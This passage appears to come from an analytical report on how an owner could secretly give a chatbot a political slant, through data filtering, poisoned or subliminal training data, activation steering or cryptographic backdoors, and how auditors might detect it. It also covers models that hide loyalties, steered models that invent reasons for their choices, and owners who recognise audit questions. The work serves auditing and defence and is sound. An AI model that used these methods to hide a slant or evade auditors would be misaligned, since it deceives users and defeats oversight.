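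The team also tested the method on the score-exploiting model from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. AI agents that could read the descriptions found the root cause more effectively than agents with other tools. They could succeed without the training data that earlier methods needed. But neither this behaviour nor the word game is political, and a secret word or an odd habit may be easier to describe than a difference in emphasis.

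### How often the descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these descriptions contain false claims about the text "at a substantial rate", which stayed roughly the same as training went on. In one case, a description generated from a passage about Korean historical records named a royal chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

This kind of mistake makes sense given how the tool learns. Even the wrong chronicle's name indicates that the passage is about Korean history, which helps the second copy rebuild the activation. When the team deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction most, followed by false claims on a related subject, then unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to show reliably whether any single claim was true.

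The tool's statements about the general theme were true more often than its statements about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby points in the text were more likely to be true. An auditor would learn little from a theme such as "The answer is about employment." A claim such as "The user lives in a swing state, so stress the job losses" would be close to proof of a slant, but the tool tends to get such specific claims wrong. The error measurements also cover only claims about the input text, which people can check. Nobody can directly check a claim about what the model is inclined to do.

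False alarms can build up, as they do with daily testing, because an auditor will read many descriptions. But they were rare when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 descriptions from each conversation for signs that Claude thought it was being tested. The researchers flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing tests.

An auditor can also test a description by editing it. The team took descriptions that said the model would be rewarded for even numbers, changed the reward to a penalty, rebuilt the activations, and used the difference to steer the model, which then chose odd numbers much more often. If a description of our owner's assistant mentioned Michigan, the auditor could change it to Texas and see whether job losses became less prominent in the assistant's answers. That would be much stronger evidence than the description alone. A failed edit would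 be weaker evidence against the description, since edits meant to change the rhyme Claude had planned for a poem worked only about half the time.

### How far developers trust these tools

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand neural networks fully and towards safety work with nearer-term results. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their answers and written reasoning may reveal less. Anthropic's live systems already use monitors based on translating activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

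The move matters for auditing because only a nearly full account of a model could show that it contains no slant. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, is optimistic about using these methods to demonstrate that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). The same applies to political slants. A description that keeps mentioning swing states gives an auditor something to test, but a thousand unremarkable descriptions may mean only that the auditor read the wrong activations.

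The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. An owner can also train a model so that readings of its activations fail, so a clean result is less reassuring when the owner has a reason to hide something.

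## What if the slant comes from the choice of training data?

Auditors use probes, steering and activation oracles to examine a finished model. If the slant comes from data curation, they could also examine the texts the model learned from. The evidence would depend on whether the owner left texts out, added texts, or picked which examples or raters to use in fine-tuning.

### Leaving texts out, adding them and choosing between them

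Before pretraining a new assistant, our owner could delete half of the web articles that report few job losses from past minimum-wage increases, or keep them all but show them to the model less often.

This is the hardest kind of slant to prove. The articles left after filtering may all be accurate, so an auditor who reads them will find nothing to object to. The auditor also has no unslanted earlier version of the model to compare, because the slant was there from the start of training. Comparing the base and assistant versions would not help, since both learned from the same pretraining texts. And every developer filters its data to remove spam, duplicates and badly written pages, so the existence of a filter does not prove a slant.

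The deletion could also be small. In a sample of the main pretraining dataset for OLMo 3, a model with public training data, Ceron and colleagues classed 3.84% of documents as left-leaning and 2.17% as right-leaning. Deleting left-leaning documents equal to 1.7% of the sample would have equalised the two sides, and ordinary filters usually discard far more than that. A filter can also have political effects that nobody intended. For example, one that removed campaign websites more often than academic papers would change the mix of articles on the minimum wage.

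Some developers openly leave out political material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains why the model's developers filtered Russian-language text by topic. Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's, so the available text on some subjects is one-sided regardless of what Russians think. Many people would find this filtering reasonable, but an owner could use the same procedure to remove one side of a legitimate debate, and outsiders might never learn of it if the owner didn't publish the reasons.

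Adding slanted texts leaves more evidence. If our owner commissions 10,000 articles about job losses, or includes existing ones several times, an auditor with the dataset can find them.

In fine-tuning, the owner can keep the answers that stress job losses and discard the rest, or recruit raters who oppose the increase. Even if all the raters were honest, the choice of whom to hire would create the slant. The dataset would contain their ratings but probably not their politics. An auditor would therefore need the recruitment records, or could ask a more varied group to rate the same answers and compare the results.

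Selecting training data can have a large effect even when nobody writes a new answer. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) started with 740,000 existing pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. They used another team's method to choose 25,000 pairs that would encourage sycophancy, then trained five models on them. All five became more inclined to agree with users' mistakes. The team that devised the method had found that pairs chosen this way appeared unrelated to the behaviour they produced.

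### State media in the training data

Ceron and colleagues found only a correlation between a model's politics and its training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing a cause in *State media control influences large language models*, which reports six studies, five of them about China.

The researchers first collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from the web, for documents that shared long sequences of words with those articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching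 documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would have missed most of the copied text.

The team tested whether commercial models had learned from state media text by giving them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general.

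In the third study, an experiment, the team further pretrained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on one of three sets of Chinese texts: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of the remaining web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but less so. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on 64,000 web pages answered yes, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

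This is good evidence that the content of pretraining data can cause a political slant. However, the team added the articles after the main pretraining, to a model that had seen little Chinese. The effect might be smaller if the same articles were mixed into a much larger Chinese dataset from the start.

The remaining studies looked for the same pattern in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to identical questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, and about 50% of the time when the question wasn't about China. The pattern also appeared with real users' questions. Another study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to be more favourable to the government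 in the local language than in English. This result is only a correlation, but Waight and colleagues have replicated it on newer models, along with the phrase completions and the Chinese–English comparison.

### The Pravda network

Waight and colleagues believe the Chinese government has influenced these models indirectly and probably unintentionally. The Pravda network looks more deliberate. It republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In early 2025 it consisted of about 150 websites, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers suspect it is aimed at chatbots, because it seems to make little effort to attract human readers.

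*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council research group DFRLab, looked for the Pravda network in Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text used to train models. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab says this will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy.

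That is more than the evidence supports. Each monthly crawl contains about 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one crawl, they would make up one item in 50,000. They could matter more on subjects that few others write about. But a page's presence in the archive doesn't mean a model learned from it, as DFRLab's other tests show. DFRLab gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of known articles and checked whether the model could continue them. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article from the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It could not reproduce material from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab could not test Pravda itself, because most of its pages are more recent than the model's training data.

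Estimates of how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's false claims vary widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had done so in 33% of answers. The following month, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* put 13 questions to four chatbots from two countries, several times each. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Almost all the citations came in answers to questions about obscure details that only Pravda covered, which suggests the chatbots cited it for lack of better sources. The paper also criticises NewsGuard for counting answers that mentioned a claim but flagged it as disinformation.

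These chatbots could search the web, so neither test shows what was in the training data. An owner who wants to fix the problem can block a site from search results immediately, but removing its influence from the weights may require expensive retraining.

### Outside influence and the owner's choice

A model that repeats Kremlin claims could have learned them because Russia planted them online, because the owner added them on purpose, or because nobody checked the training data. The answers alone won't show which. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* separates bias that models inherit from their training data from restrictions that companies impose to meet government requirements, but outsiders often can't tell which they are seeing. A developer's home region affects its choice of texts, the languages it supports and its rules on acceptable answers, and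 *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that these effects are hard to separate from outside.

Someone with the owner's dataset could compare it with the raw web archive. If Pravda pages are equally common in both, the owner probably did nothing about them. If they are ten times as common in the dataset, the owner's selection favoured them, though perhaps by accident.

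The same comparison could reveal missing texts. Suppose half of the minimum-wage articles in the archive report few job losses, and the owner deletes half of those, so their share falls to a third. An auditor would need about 135 minimum-wage articles from each collection to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, according to the formula for comparing answers before and after an update. This is much less work than searching for a hidden trigger. But the auditor has to think of checking the minimum wage, and the owner may have drawn on books and licensed news as well as the public archive. A difference would also show that the filter had a political effect without showing that the owner intended it.

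### Screening the data for slanted examples

An auditor can look directly for texts that an owner has added. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes a test of this. Lamerton and Roger took the conversations that had taught their model to serve a politician and mixed them with increasing amounts of ordinary chat. They drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. The table shows how many of the conversations rated 5 were poisoned, meaning they came from the set that taught the loyalty.

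| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Conversations rated 5 | Truly poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Screening the training data worked far better than questioning the finished models, which had revealed almost nothing. Models trained on these three mixtures still showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of the conversations meant to trigger it, so even the lowest concentration was dangerous.

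The apparent decline could be chance, because the counts are very small. One out of three is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 6% to 79%. Some decline would be expected anyway, since Haiku wrongly gave the top rating to two ordinary conversations in every sample, no matter how few conversations were poisoned.

Lamerton and Roger point out that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. In their data, the assistant encourages political violence, so conversations get flagged. Our owner's data probably wouldn't be, because Haiku would be unlikely to give a 5 to an answer about job losses. OpenAI's moderation checks similarly passed Graham's right-leaning economics examples.

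A small sample can also miss the slanted texts altogether. If one document in 1,000 is slanted, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none is

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ = 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905,

or about 90%. The auditor would need a sample of about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and would still have to recognise it.

A computer can screen the whole dataset instead, but it would raise many false alarms. Suppose a screening model catches 40% of slanted documents and wrongly flags 2% of the others, roughly Haiku's rates in this experiment. In a million documents, of which 1,000 are slanted, it would flag 400 slanted ones and about 20,000 unslanted ones, so only about one flag in 50 would be right. The auditor could narrow the search to documents about the minimum wage, where the slanted ones should be much more concentrated, but would first have to suspect that subject.

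### Traits that reviewers can't see in the data

Screening can miss a slant in training data, however closely someone reads the text. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when that output has nothing to do with the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. In the best-known example, which Hu and colleagues describe, a model told to love cats produces sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, then names cats as its favourite animal more often. Language models that inspected the numbers could not work out which animal was involved.

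*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) warns that even an auditor who traced the behaviour to the right data might not understand how the two are connected. In effect, the numbers reflect accidental associations inside the model that produced them, which would explain why the behaviour transfers most reliably between models derived from the same original.

Subliminal learning may be too fragile to help an owner much. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they updated all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on. The effect also depended on the system prompt. A model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving model mentioned wolves in 50% of answers about its favourite animal under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt.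 However, Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. Hu and colleagues also brought out hidden preferences in models that had shown no sign of them by changing how they trained the models.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to politics and to realistic data. The researchers trained models on brief answers to everyday requests, such as converting temperatures or explaining a computing term. The model that wrote the answers favoured Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and the researchers removed every answer in which they could detect the preference. Models trained on the remaining answers usually adopted the same preference, even when they came from a different company than the model that wrote the answers.

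The team then tried 11 defences that act on the data. Some used information that a real auditor would not have, such as a description of exactly how the attack worked and whom it favoured. The main filters flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as in clean data. One flagged answer suggested "bin liners" for a party, presumably because the term is British. After training on the pro-Reagan data, GPT-4.1 named Reagan as its favourite in 80% of answers when the team had removed a random tenth of the examples, 64% when it had applied the best-informed filter, and 60% when another model had reworded every answer. The only defence that completely stopped any attack was a classifier trained on actual poisoned examples, which worked for Stalin but failed for the other three.

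These results show that an auditor can't rule out a slant by reading the training data. Draganov and colleagues thought the examples looked harmless, though they did not formally test human reviewers. The experiments are less informative about how strong a slant an owner could hide. The training data usually consisted entirely of poisoned answers, and the effect depended on their share rather than their number, so an owner would find it harder to slant a model by hiding a few in a large dataset. Naming a favourite president is also very different from giving slanted advice about wages. The slant could still be detectable in the finished model. Direct questions raised suspicion in every test of the simple pro-Reagan model, compared with 30% of tests of a clean one, but were much less effective when the preference depended on a trigger.

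### Using the model to read its own data

Hu and colleagues developed a way to find traits that reviewers miss. They search for a system prompt that would make the original model likely to produce the answers in the dataset. For a candidate prompt s, they calculate

L(s) = average of −log p(y | x, s),

where x is a request in the dataset, y is the answer, and p is the probability that the model gives to that answer under the prompt. A lower L means a better fit. If the model wrote the answers under a secret prompt, then with enough data no other prompt should fit better than the secret one.

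There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so the team finds a list of numbers that works like a well-fitting prompt, has the model put it into words, and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. On number sequences from models with a preference for a particular animal, this method produced a prompt naming the animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while seven conventional search methods never did.

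The method also worked on the 25,000 pairs chosen to encourage sycophancy, for at least some models. One recovered prompt contained a promise to compliment the user and never say anything negative, followed by a digression about carbohydrates. An auditor would need to test such a prompt before relying on it. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost never suggested a hidden trait.

For our owner's fine-tuning data, the search might return an instruction to stress job losses. Hu and colleagues did not test political slants, and they used models with no more than 8 billion parameters. The auditor would also need both the dataset and a model to run. Someone without the data can instead compare the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, if they have both sets. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified hidden traits from the weight change alone.

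### How many models have open training data?

Very few developers publish everything a model learned from. Ceron and colleagues mention OLMo 3, Pythia, Falcon 2, SmolLM3, Marin and Apertus, none of which powers a leading chatbot. Several of these models were trained partly on the same large datasets, so the team could choose only three whose data did not overlap. Of those three, only OLMo 3 came with its fine-tuning data and intermediate versions.

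If the training data is open, an auditor can check it directly for a suspected slant. Researchers have built tools that search training data for words and phrases. One team used such a tool to find documents related to 32 US Supreme Court cases, and reported a strong correlation between the positions in the documents and those of the models. An auditor who suspected a slant on the minimum wage could similarly find every article on the subject and count how many stressed job losses.

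Auditors can also use open datasets as a baseline. The political stances in the four pretraining datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined were very similar across eight policy issues, with an average correlation of 0.96. So ordinary filtering seems to change the strength of a political lean more than its direction. A dataset that leaned the opposite way on one issue would stand out, and an auditor could reasonably ask its owner why.

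For closed models, outsiders can at least test what a model has memorised, as Waight and colleagues and DFRLab did. This can show that a text was probably in the training data, but not that the owner left one out. If a model can't continue an article that reports few job losses, the owner may have removed the article from the training data, or the model may have trained on it once without memorising it.

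## What if the slant is added to the model's activations while it runs?

An owner can slant a model by altering its activations as it answers, without changing its prompt, weights or training data. Auditors can use the same technique, activation steering, to test a model.

### Making and adding a steering vector

The steering vector is the difference between the model's average activations, at one layer, on passages against the $15 minimum wage and on passages for it:

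v = μ_against − μ_for.

Whenever the model runs, the serving software changes the activations h at that layer to

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) for the passages against the increase and (1, 2) for those in favour. Then v = (2, −1). With α = 0.5 the software adds (1, −0.5), so (4, 4) becomes (5, 3.5). The later layers work from the altered numbers, and the answer should lean towards the arguments against. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers instead of two.

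The layer at which the slant is added matters. Tam steered Llama at layer 18 of 32. At layer 14, the model's representation of party had only just become stable, and a change at the last layer would have had no later layers to carry it into the answer.

Adding the slant takes only a few extra lines of code. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, a 2026 paper on emotion in a speech model, a short function adds the vector to a layer's output. The function keeps a separate row of numbers for each input the model is processing, and a row of zeros leaves that input unsteered. Our owner could use the same method to steer users in Michigan while everyone else gets ordinary answers from the same running model.

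### How far steering moves the answers

In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet for 24 hours. Its researchers had found a feature in the model that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and they increased that feature's activation. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommended spending $10 on the bridge toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge.

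Political steering can be less conspicuous. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) varied 29 features in the same model and tested it with multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50% (apparently percentage points), and turning up one for left-wing ideologies reduced them by 47%. Settings between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's general knowledge. Beyond that range, its accuracy fell sharply, and at some settings the model became unusable.

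The effects also spread to other topics. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration itself increased them by only 3.9%. Even a feature labelled "political neutrality" increased them by 24%. In a small comparison, prompts had similar side effects, so steering may not confine a slant to one topic any better than a prompt does.

Tam found that steering also affected some answers to questions that weren't openly political. When she asked Llama where in the United States to move, steering it to the left produced Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle. Steering it to the right produced five cheaper cities, including Oklahoma City and Omaha. Advice on cars and home energy barely changed.

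Steering along a political direction doesn't always change a model's answers. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam steered Llama with single features, such as one for attacks on the Biden administration. The base version then called federal diversity programmes "a joke", but the assistant version still described them neutrally. The broader partisan direction did change the assistant's answers, so an owner might have to try several directions.

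Steering that works in one language can keep the model from giving usable answers in another. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* derived steering vectors from English texts and applied them to a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's attention heads. On the Political Compass Test, the vectors shifted the English answers in the intended direction under all 11 wordings of the instructions. The table shows the average number of the test's 62 statements that got no usable answer at the highest steering strength tested.

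| Language | Unsteered | Steered towards conservative | Steered towards liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Slovenian | 0 | 0 | 11.5 |
| French | 8.2 | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0 | 30.2 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 37.1 | 34.5 |

An auditor who tested only in English would miss the damage. But an auditor can treat unusable answers as a sign of steering only if they know how the unsteered model behaves, because in a separate test without steering, the same model failed to give usable answers to about 27 statements in Spanish and 29 in Russian.

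All these political shifts come from researchers' experiments, not from a chatbot whose owner was secretly steering it. Anthropic did release Golden Gate Claude to the public, but it announced the change, which concerned a bridge rather than politics. Secret political steering could easily go unrecognised, because users would see only the model's answers.

### What each auditor would see

Anyone who extracts the system prompt will find nothing wrong with it. An auditor can question the model as they would for any other way of adding the slant, since the answers still dwell on job losses. The questions need to be varied, because a vector that works on some inputs can fail or even reverse on others, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) warns.

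Steering may also change how a model answers. In one example from *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026), a model responded to the statement "I am very organized and like things in their proper place". It replied that a language model has no such preferences when unsteered, but accepted the statement as something it would say when steered. A change like this could make an auditor suspicious, but a new prompt or further training could cause it too.

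If our owner steers the model in the developer interface as well as the app, the slant will remain when the auditor removes the system prompt, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that it lies in the weights. If a downloaded copy gives balanced answers, the auditor can rule out that copy's weights, but the slant could still come from steering, a hidden prompt, a filter or different weights in the hosted model.

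Comparing the stored weights with the released ones won't reveal the steering, because they are identical. The auditor would need to inspect the serving software or record activations from the live service. With live activations, the auditor can run the same text through the released weights and subtract one set of activations from the other. Before the steered layer, the difference is essentially zero. At that layer, in our example, it is (1, −0.5) at every position the owner steers, whatever the text is about. Fine-tuning leaves a much messier difference, which researchers have to average over thousands of passages.

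The auditor would find a line of code and a stored list of numbers in the serving software. Unlike a slanted prompt, the list can't be understood just by reading it. The auditor could translate it into words with the logit lens, or add it to the released model's activations and see how the answers change. The passages the owner used to make the list would be better evidence of intent, if the owner had kept them.

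### When steering becomes a change to the weights

If the owner adds the same vector at every position in every conversation, they can get an identical result by changing the model file. Many layers end by multiplying their input x by a matrix W and adding a constant list of numbers b, called a bias term. Steering the output gives

(Wx + b) + αv = Wx + (b + αv),

so replacing b with b + αv has exactly the same effect. Suppose Wx is (3, 4) and b is (1, 0), which gives the output (4, 4). Changing b to (2, −0.5) gives (5, 3.5), as steering did.

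*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) stores steering vectors this way, as parameters of the model's layers. However, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) shows that a bias inside a layer is not quite equivalent to a constant added to the layer's output, because the layer transforms the bias first.

Writing the vector into the file would let the owner use ordinary serving software, but it would also leave lasting evidence. Anyone who compared every parameter with the original would find that only one list of numbers had changed, by αv. In Llama 3.1 8B, that list would be about one parameter in two million, but the change would be far easier to interpret than a normal update, which changes billions. A comparison limited to the matrices would miss it. Llama's layers have no bias terms, so the owner would have to add one, and the file would contain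 an entry that the original lacks.

A constant can't reproduce every kind of steering. For instance, it can't apply the slant only to users in Michigan, or vary the size of the push with the activation, as Tam's method did. An owner who wants that flexibility has to keep the steering in the serving software, where a comparison of weights won't find it.

### Can a model report that someone is steering it?

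An auditor with only a chat window might ask the model whether anything has altered its activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic by injecting concepts such as "dust" or "poetry" into Claude models. The prompt explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model detected one. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't infer the answer from its own words.

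Other researchers have repeated the experiment on models with downloadable weights. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts and two very large models. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) stopped steering before asking the question and measured the probability of a "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also removed the direction in the activations that makes a model refuse requests, in case that direction was suppressing reports of injections. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) trained models to report injections and tested them on new concepts.

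| Study | Model and conditions | Injections reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1, best settings | about 20%, correctly named | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, depending on layer | 4% to 54% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B, depending on layer | 4% to 32% | 0 of 50 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, no background document | 0.3% | 0.2% |
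| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Same model, given a document on how introspection might work | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B, unaltered | 10.8% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | Same model, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Rivera and Africa | Qwen 2.5 32B, after training | 95.5% | 0% |

A denial is therefore weak evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is being steered. If the model reports steering in 20% of the cases where it occurs and never reports it falsely, a denial lowers that chance only to 44%.

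A "yes" is more informative to the auditor, but how informative depends on the question. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that the model had noticed the concept. Steering can also make a model agree with plainly false claims. At one setting, the Qwen model Lederman and Mahowald tested claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

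A model may correctly report an injection without identifying the slant. Lederman and Mahowald's models often reported an injection but named the wrong concept, and about three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". A report also doesn't establish how the slant was introduced. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got similar accuracy when they falsely told their model that they had altered its weights.

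Rivera and Africa's training made models much better at detecting injected vectors, but mainly those similar to the ones used in training. The trained version of Gemma 2 9B detected almost no injections at low strength, and only 1% to 9% of vectors made with three quite different methods. Training also made the models easier to steer towards wrong answers. An outsider could train a downloaded copy this way, but that wouldn't change the copy on the owner's servers.

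These experiments probably also overstate how well a model would detect a political slant, because "dust" has nothing to do with the conversation, whereas job losses are a normal thing to mention in an answer about wages. A state can also affect a model's behaviour without the model reporting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a pain state that changed what models did, but they reported it at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in matched controls.

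Asking a steered model to explain its answer may mislead the auditor further. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), researchers steered two reasoning models as they decided whether to take an action. On one benchmark, steering them towards acting reversed more than half of their decisions, and the models often invented reasons for the new choice. If an auditor asked our owner's assistant why it had dwelt on job losses, it might well give a sensible economic argument unrelated to the steering.

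## Can an owner defeat an audit, and what access would prevent it?

Most of the tests described so far assume that the owner doesn't interfere with the audit. An owner who wants to hide a slant could design it so that tests can't detect it, or keep the auditor from testing the slanted model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some hidden behaviours are practically impossible to detect in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In its main example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans, and the company keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can get an application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it.

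Call an honestly trained model h and a backdoored one h̃. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where A gives 1 when it flags a model, and ε is negligibly small. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The formula means that any such test flags backdoored models hardly more often than honest ones, so it does no better than guessing.

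The theorem covers every classifier when auditors have black-box access. The company adds a component that checks each input for a valid digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. Ordinary inputs don't contain one, so the model behaves normally. When an input does contain one, the component gives whatever answer the company wants. Without the key, an auditor can't find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

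Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a narrower theorem, that a backdoor can be hidden from auditors who have the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random. The company trains the network honestly on the right data, but draws the "random" weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the pattern to an input reverses the network's answer. This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature version, because anyone who sees the same input with and without the pattern can work out what the pattern is.

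Both theorems depend on unproved assumptions that no one had refuted as of December 2026. The black-box theorem requires only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Breaking one signature scheme wouldn't refute it, because the company could build another from any remaining one-way function. The white-box theorem requires that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Post-quantum cryptography relies on the same kind of problem, and *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) still assumes that such problems are hard.

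The white-box theorem doesn't apply directly to chatbots. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), it requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, and nobody can write down such a distribution for a pretrained model. Other researchers have extended the idea to language models, but they rely on a cryptographic technique that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the result to networks with more than one hidden layer and to tests that aren't efficient, though its backdoors also work through small changes to the input.

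### Could a political slant be undetectable in this sense?

An owner could not use an undetectable backdoor to hide a slant that reaches many people. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the inputs that trigger such a backdoor must be extremely rare in ordinary data, because otherwise an auditor would find them by chance. If the owner's assistant dwells on job losses for everyone who mentions living in Michigan, an auditor can trigger the slant by mentioning Michigan too. For the theorem to apply, the trigger would have to be something like a digital signature, which voters don't include in their questions. The owner's software could insert one, but then an inspector could find the code that does it.

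This kind of backdoor would suit an owner who wants to slant only a few chosen conversations, such as those with staff drafting a minimum-wage bill.

The theorem also has little bearing on slants that owners create in the usual way, by training on slanted examples. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors made by tampering with training data would probably be detectable. The title of an October 2026 paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, states the same position. The tests on secretly loyal models showed that trained slants can be very hard to find, but nobody has proved that they must be.

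The theorem does rule out a certificate that a model contains no hidden behaviour at all. Further training wouldn't necessarily remove the behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training no longer changes it. Kane's method, which trains a suspect model a little and measures how fast it learns, would fail on such a network, but any auditor would be suspicious of a model that learned nothing from hundreds of examples.

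### Showing the auditor a different model

An owner can mislead an auditor without cryptography if the auditor sees only what the owner chooses to show. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides during tests but emitted up to 40 times that limit on the road.

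A chatbot's owner could similarly give balanced answers to anyone who seemed to be testing it. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot et al., 2024) proves that if a company can adjust its answers and its model is flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing questions measures unequal treatment of groups better than choosing them at random. Such a company can answer the auditor's questions fairly without changing how it answers anyone else's.

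Even partial recognition makes an audit much more expensive. Without interference, an auditor needs about 390 answers before and after an update to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share saying that a $15 minimum wage would cost too many jobs. If the owner recognises 80% of the auditor's questions and gives the old answers to those, the auditor sees a rise to only 52%. The same formula now gives

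n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2496) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800,

so the auditor needs about 25 times as many answers. If the owner recognises every question, no number is enough.

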